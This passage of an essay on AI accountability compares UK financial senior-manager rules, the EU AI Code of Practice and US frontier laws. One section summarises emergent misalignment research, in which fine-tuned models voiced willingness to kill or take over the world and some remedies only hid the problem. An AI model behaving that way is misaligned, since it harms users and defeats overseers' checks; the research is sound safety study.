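On 19 October 2026 the FCA published its examples in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). They apply to AI that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier or receives inside another product. Several law firms and legal publishers have described the document, and their accounts of what it expects from senior managers largely agree:

- A senior manager should be accountable for AI in their own business area and own its risks from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The firm should also be able to explain who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.
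- Managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks, and seek information and expertise where they need it (National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026)).
- They do not have to become technical specialists, but they must understand the risks well enough to exercise effective oversight, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) explains.
- Human review should be a real challenge to the AI's output. The FCA is concerned that a firm may feel safe because somebody checks each decision, while the fault in the model remains.

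The FCA thus chose to spread responsibility for AI among the managers who already run each area. In the recruitment case, the bank's senior manager for personnel would answer for the hiring tool, and the chief information officer might answer for keeping it running and secure.

The National Law Review describes poor practice at firms that started using AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and adding controls afterwards left gaps in accountability. By contrast, one firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses in advance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

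It is debatable whether this answers the Treasury Committee. The FCA met the deadline and settled two points that had worried managers. It doesn't expect them to have technical mastery, and responsibility follows the business area. But the Committee had asked how much assurance is enough, and the FCA's examples are illustrative and create no new requirements, so each firm must still decide what is proportionate. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings shed "little light on regulatory expectations" (Rundle, 2026, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). Lewis Silkin, another law firm, is more positive and finds a clear indication of the regulator's thinking. Both firms advise clients on these rules, so neither has an obvious reason to call them simple.

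Rundle seems closer to the truth on the Committee's particular question. A manager might read a supplier's test results, find that they covered only American applicants, and buy the tool anyway because a recruiter would check every rejection. Under the FCA's principles, this manager should understand the risk and not rely too much on the recruiter, but the principles don't establish whether the manager should have paid for a new test, run a small trial or refused to buy. The TSB decision is more useful because the PRA identified the letter that Abarca relied on and explained why it was inadequate.

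The FCA can reasonably argue that a detailed list of tests would soon go out of date, and that managers might treat it as all they had to do. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator would update the examples as the technology changes. If it adds cases in which a manager's steps were nearly good enough, firms may gradually get the answer the Committee wanted.

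### Does personal accountability change behaviour?

The official evidence is favourable but weak. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of survey respondents thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. A bank's managers are best placed to notice a change there, so their view is some evidence of one. But they were answering their own regulator, and they may have been describing improved record-keeping rather than better decisions.

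Researchers would struggle to get much better evidence from British data, because the regime covered all banks from the same day and other post-crisis reforms were changing banks' capital, pay and structure in the same years. They could compare banks with insurers, which joined later, but the two businesses are so different that the comparison would prove little.

Stronger evidence comes from a much older setting, New England banking between 1867 and 1880, which Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied in *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021). New laws had protected some of a married couple's property from the husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less to lose personally if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the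 depression of the 1870s. A banker's wedding date has little to do with his skill, so personal liability probably explains the difference.

That supports the idea that bankers take more care when they have more of their own to lose, but it doesn't show that a modern regime has the same effect. Those bankers risked much of their household's wealth and ran small banks they could understand, while Abarca lost about a tenth of a year's income and oversaw a project with dozens of suppliers.

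In the regime's first decade, the regulators published only a handful of penalties against senior managers under its rules. In the first well-known case, the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. That case concerned his own misconduct and involved no supplier. Abarca's case is more relevant to AI, but his fine came almost five years after the move to the new platform.

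A defender of the regime can argue that there are few cases because managers are behaving well, but the low number could also mean that investigations are slow and difficult and managers know it. The FCA's work on AI gives some reason to doubt the defender's explanation. According to The Paypers, the FCA found that many firms still invest too little in AI governance, ten years after the regime began for banks. They might have invested even less without it, but personal accountability has not been enough to make every firm set up controls before using a new tool.

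In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes to halve the regime's administrative burden. Firms would have more time to replace a senior manager who left unexpectedly and would update some documents less often. The Treasury also wanted to require advance approval for fewer senior roles and to take the certification rules for less senior staff out of legislation, so that regulators could replace them with something more flexible. The proposals kept the core of the regime, a named person with a duty to take reasonable steps. Akin's *September 2026* (2026), a round-up of regulatory news, still had a separate entry on the review more than a year later. It is too early for any of these changes to have measurably affected conduct.

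The statement of responsibilities is probably the most important paperwork for AI. A firm can lose an annual certificate or two without much harm, but if its statements are out of date when it gives a new AI tool to three departments, nobody may know which manager should have tested it.

### Scapegoats and paperwork

Naming one officer can be unfair when many people contributed to a failure, as Thompson warned. TSB's board approved the move to the new platform, other executives attested that their departments were ready, and SABIS and its suppliers built the platform. Firms might also give the riskiest responsibilities to whoever is least able to refuse them.

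The regime offers some protection against this. Abarca was the most senior person responsible for IT, a statement had set out his job two years before the failure, and the PRA had to identify what he had personally failed to do. Fining him did not excuse the bank. The protection is weaker if a firm makes a manager responsible for AI without the authority to stop a project. That manager could fairly argue that there were few reasonable steps to take, and if the regulator agreed, the penalty should fall on the firm alone.

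Another worry is that managers will protect themselves with documents. TSB's 972-page memo included signed attestations from every member of the executive committee, all identical except for the extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's. Despite the memo and more than 40 reports from consultants, the bank moved to a platform that wasn't ready.

The PRA's response is encouraging because the regulator considered whether anyone had questioned what the documents said. But other managers might conclude that they need longer letters from their suppliers. A bank that uses AI could easily collect model descriptions, test reports and certificates that nobody reads. A regulator can discourage this only by asking what a manager did with the documents, which takes more time than checking that they exist.

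### A manager who cannot explain the model

Some people in the industry have argued that holding managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) describes this objection and the FCA's reply that it is reasonable to expect some understanding from a senior manager.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because managers have long answered for work they couldn't do themselves. A bank's chief executive may be unable to check the mathematics of a credit model or the code of a payment system, but does need to know how the bank tested it, where it fails, who would notice a failure and how to switch it off. Abarca was an expert in banking IT, yet he failed to ask questions that a layperson could have asked.

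Faults that no reasonable check would find remain a problem. Suppose the bank's manager tests the hiring tool thoroughly, and it behaves well until an unusual combination of qualifications and career gaps makes it reject older applicants. The manager has taken reasonable steps and has broken no rule. This is fair to the manager, but the harder a model is to test, the more harm it can do without any senior manager being at fault. A regulator could reply that using such a model for important decisions was itself unreasonable. That would protect applicants and customers, but it is a much stricter rule than the FCA has so far adopted.

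### The developer outside the regime

The regime applies to managers of financial firms, but much of the AI those firms use comes from outside suppliers. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of those the firms rated most important. The three largest suppliers of access to models accounted for 54% of supply relationships of that kind. These figures describe only the firms that took part, and Legal 500 notes that the detailed results mostly rest on 105 full responses.

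TheCityUK, which represents the British financial industry, told the Mills Review that its members wanted more clarity on how the regime applies where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. The TSB case partly clarifies how it applies. A manager must supervise the supplier, look into how it manages its own suppliers and reassess it when something goes wrong. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the manager can decline to use the product.

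That threat is weak if the few alternatives offer similar terms. The FCA recommends that firms negotiate for notice of changes to a supplier's model, according to Mondaq, but a small lender will have as little bargaining power as a small employer. Two separate problems are whether the lender could learn enough from the supplier's documents and whether the laboratory should have its own named officers.

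Regulators can partly fill the gap through separate powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Once the Treasury designates such a supplier, regulators can directly supervise its services to financial firms. These powers are mainly meant to protect financial stability, so they would help if a widely used model stopped working, but not much if it worked as usual and ranked people unfairly.

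Customers can also bypass the regulated firm. Someone who asks a general chatbot where to invest may get an answer with no bank or adviser involved, so no senior manager under the regime is accountable for it. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on such advice, according to The Paypers. The FCA has asked AI providers to add clear disclaimers, and Rathi told the Treasury Committee that the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move.

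## Named responsibility inside AI developers

When a British bank buys an AI tool, one of its senior managers is responsible for how the bank checked it. The laboratory that trained the underlying model holds much of the information that manager needs, but nobody there answers to the financial regulators. The EU now expects the most advanced laboratories to choose which of their own people are responsible for large-scale risks, but it has not copied the approvals and personal penalties of Britain's financial regime.

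### The EU code of practice

The most detailed provisions are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance with the AI Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

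Commitment 8 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the company, and divides this work into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | The job | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
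| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Help with the risk work, check it and carry out risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Advise the board on whether the risk work is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, or a sub-committee |

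A committee can therefore handle oversight, and may be able to handle assurance, but ownership and monitoring go to individual executives. Small companies can give oversight to a single board member.

The Code does not strictly require even the executives. It presumes that the arrangement in the last column is good enough, but a company can choose another if it still defines the responsibilities clearly. The Code also doesn't require companies to name anyone. Signatories must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage systemic risk, and a job title would probably be enough. The AI Office receives the framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never learn who holds which job.

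The EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's guide to interpreting the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It focuses on the four responsibilities, which the Commission thinks most need clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for companies. The Code had been out for 15 months by then, so companies had already had to work out a lot themselves.

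The guide considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each provision. It also considers two general principles of EU law that could conflict here. Under proportionality, a rule should not demand more than its aim requires, so a company might argue that a committee is enough. Under *effet utile*, a rule should have a practical effect. A company would struggle to satisfy that principle if it had four committees on a chart but nobody who could explain why it had skipped a test.

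The Commission also relates the commitment to best practice in other safety-critical industries. The commitment most resembles the "three lines" model, which is common in banking. Business managers own the risks they take, separate risk staff monitor those risks, and internal auditors check the work of both. The idea is that whoever gains from launching a product should not be the only judge of its dangers. If a head of product wants to release a model before its tests are finished, an executive with no stake in the launch is more likely to object. But Commitment 8 doesn't give that executive the power to stop the release.

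Signatories must also give the people they choose enough staff, money, information and computing power. This partly protects those people from becoming scapegoats, because a safety executive who asked for computing power to run a test and didn't get it could point to a commitment the company had broken. The Code also asks for a "healthy risk culture", which an inspector will find harder to judge than an organisation chart. It suggests signs of such a culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling able to raise concerns.

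METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a free template for the whole framework, with a section on risk responsibility. A template saves work, but it makes it easy to adopt an allocation of responsibility without considering who actually decides. TSB's executives signed almost identical attestations before the bank's failed move to a new platform.

### What the Code leaves out

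The AI Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only harmonised standards carry a legal presumption of conformity. A provider could follow the Code's arrangement exactly and still have to persuade the AI Office that it had met its duties under the Act.

If a model provider failed to meet its obligations, the European Commission would fine the provider. According to Mondaq, a formal request for information must also warn the provider of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider would pay such a fine no matter which of its executives wrote the answer.

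Few companies fall under Commitment 8. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. The US laboratory in the recruitment case would probably not be one of them, because its model is below the compute threshold for systemic risk. In that case, it would not need to allocate any of the four responsibilities.

A larger laboratory would have to name executives responsible for risk, but they would mainly manage dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Unfair hiring, a different kind of problem, could still reach them through the Code's serious-incident rules, which cover breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. By the time those rules applied, the tool would already have rejected people. A signatory that learned its model had led to such a breach would then have 15 days to make a first report,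 and the executives responsible for the risk would be in charge of the response.

### American proposals and laws

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) recommends that American law require large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan would have to identify "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying it out. Developers would confirm before each release that they had implemented the plan, and would publicly certify their compliance.

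This is clearer than the Code on one point, because outsiders could see who was in charge. Anthropic's own safety policy already included such a post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the requirement would have required little change at the company.

The proposal gives the officer a title and a job but no personal duty. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the officer should pay any penalty or need a regulator's approval. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but companies would first have 30 days to correct them. That period makes sense for a missing document but less sense for a skipped safety test, because a company could release the model, run the test three weeks later and learn only then that it should not have released it.

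California's SB 1047, a stronger rule that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Having to sign gives an executive a reason to ask questions first, which makes it harder to claim ignorance later.

SB 53, which California enacted a year later, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it, but they can put one officer, several officers or a committee in charge. The developer faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law may do more to change what senior people know. Developers must give employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns about catastrophic risks, and must share the reports with officers and directors at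 least once a quarter. A director could hardly claim in September to be unaware of a serious warning submitted through that channel in March. In Thompson's terms, this removes ignorance as an excuse, although the law does not require developers to name a responsible person in advance.

New York's legislature at first went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required each large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor signed the Act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and they amended it in 2026. The June wording is therefore evidence of what legislators would accept, but a poor guide to what companies will have to do when the Act takes effect in January 2027.

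The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The committee resembles the oversight role in Commitment 8. But the accord is voluntary, so a director who neglected the committee's work would not break the law just by breaching the accord.

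### How far this is from the financial regime

The table compares British finance with the Code and with Anthropic's proposal, which both deal directly with who is responsible inside a laboratory.

| | Financial regime | EU code, Commitment 8 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person named? | Yes, for each area of the business | Executives for some jobs, committees for others; a title may be enough | Yes, one officer for the safety plan |
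| Does a regulator approve the person? | Yes, before appointment | No; the AI Office only receives the framework | No |
| Is there a personal penalty? | Yes, including fines and bans | No; the Commission can fine the company | None proposed |
| Is there a reasonable-steps test? | Yes | No; the company must allocate the work clearly and provide the means to do it | No |
| Does the duty cover suppliers and customers? | Suppliers, yes; customers, through the rules for the manager's area | Not directly; elsewhere the Code encourages cooperation with firms that modify or build on the model | Not mentioned |

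The last row may show the biggest difference. Abarca's regulator expected him to find out whether TSB's supplier was checking its own suppliers. The Code says that working with downstream firms is important and may involve agreements to share information. Signatories must also help those firms report serious incidents. But no executive has a personal duty to ask what customers are doing with the model, or to answer when a customer asks how it behaves.

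If the laboratory refused to answer a British bank's questions about older applicants, nobody there would have to justify the refusal to a regulator.

### The case for the full financial model

The best argument for extending the regime is that a few people at each laboratory make decisions that affect everyone who uses its models, and the law seldom ties those decisions to a particular person. Suppose a laboratory plans ten tests of whether its model can help attackers break into power stations, but stops after seven and releases the model. If each team member thought somebody else had approved this, the problem of many hands has arisen again. Under the financial regime, one executive's statement of responsibilities would have covered the tests before they began, and that executive would have to show why stopping early was reasonable.

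Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a laboratory makes judgments as well as measurements when it calls a model safe. It decides what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena claims that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions and that nobody holds providers accountable for them. This slightly overstates the case for companies that have signed the Code, because they must keep track of their key decisions and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. But a company can keep that record without making anyone personally answerable for it. Martino Lena would make the choices visible through a public taxonomy, not through named officers. The two ideas would work well together, because the taxonomy would identify the decisions that somebody should sign for.

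The regime also suits a technology that changes quickly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that rules for the most advanced AI apply to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. They compare this with American regulation of financial services and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A rule based on training compute can miss a small but capable model, and it misses risks that don't come from a model's properties, such as an insider sabotaging a safety system. A senior manager's area of responsibility can cover all of these. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the companies should have to do, so their paper supports company-level regulation more than it supports named officers.

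Cost is a weaker objection for frontier AI developers than it was in finance, where the regime had to cover tens of thousands of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If each had six senior managers, a regulator would have to approve 30 to 60 people.

### The case against it

The most serious difficulty is that a reasonable-steps test needs some agreement about which steps are reasonable. The PRA could fault Abarca because a supplier with unfinished tests clearly isn't ready. But experts disagree about whether seven tests were enough for a new kind of model, and about whether a model that passed all ten is safe. A regulator could accept common practice as the standard, but then the laboratories would largely be setting it for themselves. It could instead judge each manager after something had gone wrong, when the missing test would look obvious.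 Managers who feared such judgments might avoid running any test whose result could later count against them.

A defender of personal penalties for executives could start with failures that can be judged without scientific agreement. An executive who hid a bad result, certified an unfinished test or ignored a written warning has behaved badly under any theory of AI safety. I find it hard to see a good objection to penalties in these cases.

 

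That regime would be narrower than the one in finance, though, because it would punish dishonesty and obvious neglect but not most poor judgment.

British regulators can insist on approving a bank's managers because a bank needs permission to operate. An AI developer usually needs no licence to train a model, so a regulator that rejected its head of research would have no permission to withhold. Copying the whole regime would mean licensing AI developers first, which is a much bigger step than naming an officer. Many of the executives also live in California. The EU can threaten a company's European sales, but it would find it harder to collect a fine from an executive there.

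Regulators would also need more staff. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people just to handle the duties companies already had. Investigating individuals also seems to be slow, since Abarca was fined five years after TSB's failure.

Extending the financial regime to AI laboratories is not yet a prominent proposal, even in Britain, where the regime began. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee identified ten gaps, including weak powers to inspect models and halt their release, but did not list the lack of named officers among them. It suggested that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary.

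That duty would probably have to come first. In a case like Abarca's, the regulator first shows that the firm broke a rule, and British law sets few rules for AI laboratories. The EU already has such rules in the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. It could require one executive to sign each safety report that a laboratory sends to the AI Office, and penalise that executive for knowingly false statements. It would not need to license anyone or decide how many tests are enough.

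## Whether a small modification can greatly change a model's behaviour

With its one-third threshold, the European Commission uses compute to judge how much a firm has changed a model. This works only if large changes in behaviour take a lot of training, but experiments since 2025 show that a few thousand examples can be enough to cause them. The experiments also show that many small modifications do little harm, and that compute is a poor predictor of which ones are harmful.

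### Emergent misalignment

Since 2023, researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data are harmless, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) recounts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a goal of taking over the world. A version trained on secure code did not behave like this. They called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on many others.

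The effect was smaller than the best-known figure suggests. That figure, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the results were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained one copy of each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated both runs with a different random seed. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

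To test the copies, the researchers had each one complete 240 sentence openings three times and used another AI model to score the endings. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Any fine-tuning can make a model's answers slightly worse, so the difference between the two copies shows what the insecure code added.

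GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and 13 on the sentence test, but the open models mostly did not. When Schreiber and Goldstein then trained the open models on reckless medical advice, the results were much worse.

| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open models that became more misaligned | 2 of 12 in both runs; 3 more in one run | 12 of 12 |
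| Became less truthful | About half | 7 of 12 |
| Cases in which stopping early prevented misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill | 5 of 7 | None |

The medical result in the first row is less surprising because the sentence test includes questions about people's safety, so it partly measures what the training taught. The loss of truthfulness is better evidence that the effect spreads. After training on insecure code, the only open models affected in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters, so a firm that tested its data on a small, cheap model might wrongly conclude that the data were safe for a large one.

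### How little training it took

The Commission's formula for training compute allows a rough estimate of how small these modifications were, since the share depends only on the amount of text. Suppose each of the 5,400 examples came to 1,000 tokens, and the original model had learned from 15 trillion tokens, like the laboratory's model in the recruitment case:

5.4 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.000036%

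To reach the one-third threshold, the researchers would have needed more than 900,000 times as much text. Both inputs are assumptions, but even a combined error of a factor of a thousand would leave the experiment far below it. The specialist firm in the recruitment case, which used 0.007%, trained on nearly 200 times as much text as the researchers did.

A model can learn the narrow task even faster. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code after 8 of 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, but was not yet misaligned on other subjects.

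This is probably more relevant to hiring than the threats of violence are. The specialist firm's records could do harm without making the model dangerous in general, just by teaching it to prefer younger applicants as part of the task it is learning. None of these experiments used hiring records, but if 1,000 examples can teach a model to write bad code, a million applications could easily teach it to select applicants unfairly.

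### When small modifications do little

Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with the smallest kind of LoRA add-on. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is considerably more brittle than earlier work implies. In those experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the effect came from the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

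Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of data, since medical advice affected every model Schreiber and Goldstein tried, while insecure code affected few. The training method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning (which adjusts all the weights) on a 32-billion-parameter model and calls the effect "method-conditional" in its subtitle.

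The sceptics also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, so their results don't support the assumption behind the threshold. If anything, the results make the problem harder for a modifier, because a firm can search its data for harmful content but is unlikely to check whether its bad examples are longer than its good ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually does much less damage. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design. That increase matters, but most firms that adapt a model to their own documents will not end up with one that threatens people.

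Simple precautions can help too. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not let Schreiber and Goldstein stop partway and inspect GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the coding skill. But Schreiber and Goldstein took this precaution as customers, and OpenAI's service trained GPT-4o on the insecure code, so the experiment is no evidence that a laboratory's own checks would stop such a modification.

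Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that emergent misalignment is preventable is too confident, because they could not prevent it with medical advice without giving up more than a tenth of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Some remedies may also only hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three remedies that laboratories use reduced the misalignment, but some of it reappeared in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts.

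### Why a lower threshold would not help

The Commission could not solve this problem by lowering the threshold from one third to, say, 1%, because no compute threshold could separate the secure and insecure copies of each model. Both copies went through the same number of steps on the same number of examples, so they used about the same compute, but only the insecure one became dangerous. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change the compute either. A low threshold would also cover a great many firms that had done nothing risky.

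*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests, as an example, a limit of 10% of the compute that brings an original model under regulation. Under the EU's 10²³ FLOP criterion, the limit would be 10²² FLOP. The specialist firm's 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP would still be only about 1/24 of that.

The Commission's high threshold is therefore easier to defend than the experiments might suggest, because it keeps the rule simple even if compute can't identify the dangerous modifications. A firm can calculate its modification's share of the original training compute before it starts training, and an inspector can check the calculation afterwards. Even critics who want a broader test praise the threshold's clarity, including Hacker and Holweg (2025) in *The regulation of fine-tuning*.

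The Commission could add that provider status would achieve little here. Unless the model has systemic risk, the provider's duties don't require it to show that the model behaves well. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* calls the duties manageable. That may be so, but a firm with five employees that adapts a model for each of 30 customers would have to meet them 30 times.

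Williams and colleagues compare other features that a law could measure. Most would cost a small firm little, but most have the same weakness as compute.

| What the law could count | What a small firm would have to do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's size | Almost nothing; it would usually be exempt | Dangerous changes by small firms |
| Money spent on the change | Keep accounts | Cheap changes, such as removing safeguards |
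| Amount of training data | Count the data | Small harmful data sets, and changes made without training |
| Type of training data | Classify the data, which can need an expert | Harm from data that look ordinary |

### Sorting changes by type and risk

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, who studies operations management, sort changes to a model into three groups. Giving the model new instructions, connecting it to a database and lightly fine-tuning it are usually insubstantial changes. Heavy fine-tuning, training on people's ratings of its answers, and removing safeguards are usually substantial, and the firm that makes such a change becomes a provider. Distillation usually creates an entirely new model.

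They know that these labels can mislead, partly because of emergent misalignment, so they add a test with two parts:

1. The firm compares its compute with the Commission's one-third threshold.
2. Whatever the answer, it carries out "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. The method comes from engineering, where teams rank possible failures by how severe and how likely they are and how hard they would be to detect.

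A bad result on either part of the test would normally make the firm a provider, unless it had extensive evidence that the change was safe. They give the example of a model that might discriminate in housing or car insurance after being fine-tuned on skewed demographic data. They would treat that change as substantial even if the firm used very little compute. Hiring records that favour younger people are similarly skewed, so the specialist firm would probably become a provider under their test.

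Hacker and Holweg describe the burden of scanning as moderate. For a small firm it might mean a few days of staff time and a written record, as long as the scan found nothing. If it found a major risk, the firm would have to pay for proper tests or take on the provider's duties. The firm therefore has a reason to find nothing, and nobody else checks the scan unless an authority asks.

The scan also depends on what people can imagine. A careful team that looked at Betley's data in 2024 would have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but not that it would talk of taking over the world. Scanning should be much better at finding ordinary discrimination, because employers have known for decades that past hiring decisions can be biased.

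### Deciding what counts as the model

An authority needs to know whether a firm changed a model at all before asking how much the firm changed it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed definitions in academic papers, laws and standards and found the boundary between models and systems unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, the structure that determines how the parameters produce an answer. Under their proposal, a system consists of one or more models, an interface and any other components that connect the models to the world.

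Under this definition, the specialist firm changed the model, and would have done so even if it had only trained a LoRA add-on. A company that writes new standing instructions or connects a database of job descriptions has changed the system. Applying this test would cost a small firm almost nothing, because it only has to identify which component it altered.

But the test doesn't measure how much the behaviour changed. Sun and colleagues discuss AlienChat, an app whose two developers a Shanghai court convicted in September 2025 of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had built around the model had drawn out the behaviour. A firm can therefore greatly change a product's behaviour without altering the model, while a harmless adjustment to the weights would still count as a change to the model.

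Sun and colleagues criticise Hacker and Holweg for moving the uncertainty to the word "substantial". The criticism is fair, but Sun and colleagues concede that their own definitions don't settle when a change is large enough to create a new provider. The two proposals work better together, because a firm can use the definitions to find which set of rules to look at and scanning to get some idea of whether the change matters.

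### Testing the behaviour directly

The most direct alternative is to test the model before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, describes an approach in which an assessor compares the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. Where direct measurement is impractical, the assessor could use compute and data as substitutes. The Commission says the series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines, so it chose compute even though a behavioural approach was available.

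The tests are improving. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful data set with a matching harmless one. It also reports whether the model has become less capable or less coherent, or refuses more or fewer requests. This helps a firm tell whether a model has become malicious or only worse at its job.

A general test can be inexpensive to run. Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence test produces 720 short answers for each model, so a firm would need 1,440 to compare its model before and after a change. A small firm could generate and score these in a day or so. Interpreting the results would take more skill, because two AI judges that scored the same 100 answers agreed only moderately.

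The general test would also be the wrong one for the recruitment tool. The specialist firm would need pairs of applications for several kinds of job, with each pair differing only in the applicant's age. Writing them and having them checked by someone who knew how recruiters read applications might take weeks.

Using behavioural tests to decide who counts as a provider has two further drawbacks. First, a firm would learn whether it had become a provider only after training the model, which removes the certainty that the Commission wanted. Second, a large change can be an improvement. If the specialist firm had retrained a biased model to treat older applicants fairly, a test of changed behaviour alone would make it a provider for fixing the bias. The test would also have to establish whether the model had become worse, but a change can make it worse for one use and better for another.

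These drawbacks matter much less if firms have to run the test but its result doesn't decide who counts as a provider. The Commission could keep its threshold for provider status and separately require any firm that supplies a fine-tuned model to others to test the model before and after fine-tuning and pass on the results. Aviation regulators take a similar approach. Williams and colleagues explain that a company that wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft must test how the change affects the whole aircraft. The authorities may require a completely new certificate only if the change is extensive, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software.

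A laboratory that fine-tunes models for customers through its own service could take on some of the testing by running a standard test on each finished model and warning the customer about the results. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards, so the laboratory might even be able to warn the customer in advance. It would write the test once for thousands of customers, but it could not run the test for a firm that had downloaded the weights and trained them on its own computers.

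## Whether each party's causal contribution can be measured

Testing a model before and after fine-tuning shows how much the model changed, but not how many job applicants the finished tool will wrongly turn away. That also depends on how the Canadian company built the tool and whether a recruiter checks its rejections. If a party's responsibility should depend partly on its contribution, as Reed and colleagues propose, somebody has to separate these effects. Several methods can do this in theory, but all of them require facts that are hard to get and a decision about what to compare each party's conduct with.

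### When nobody's conduct was decisive

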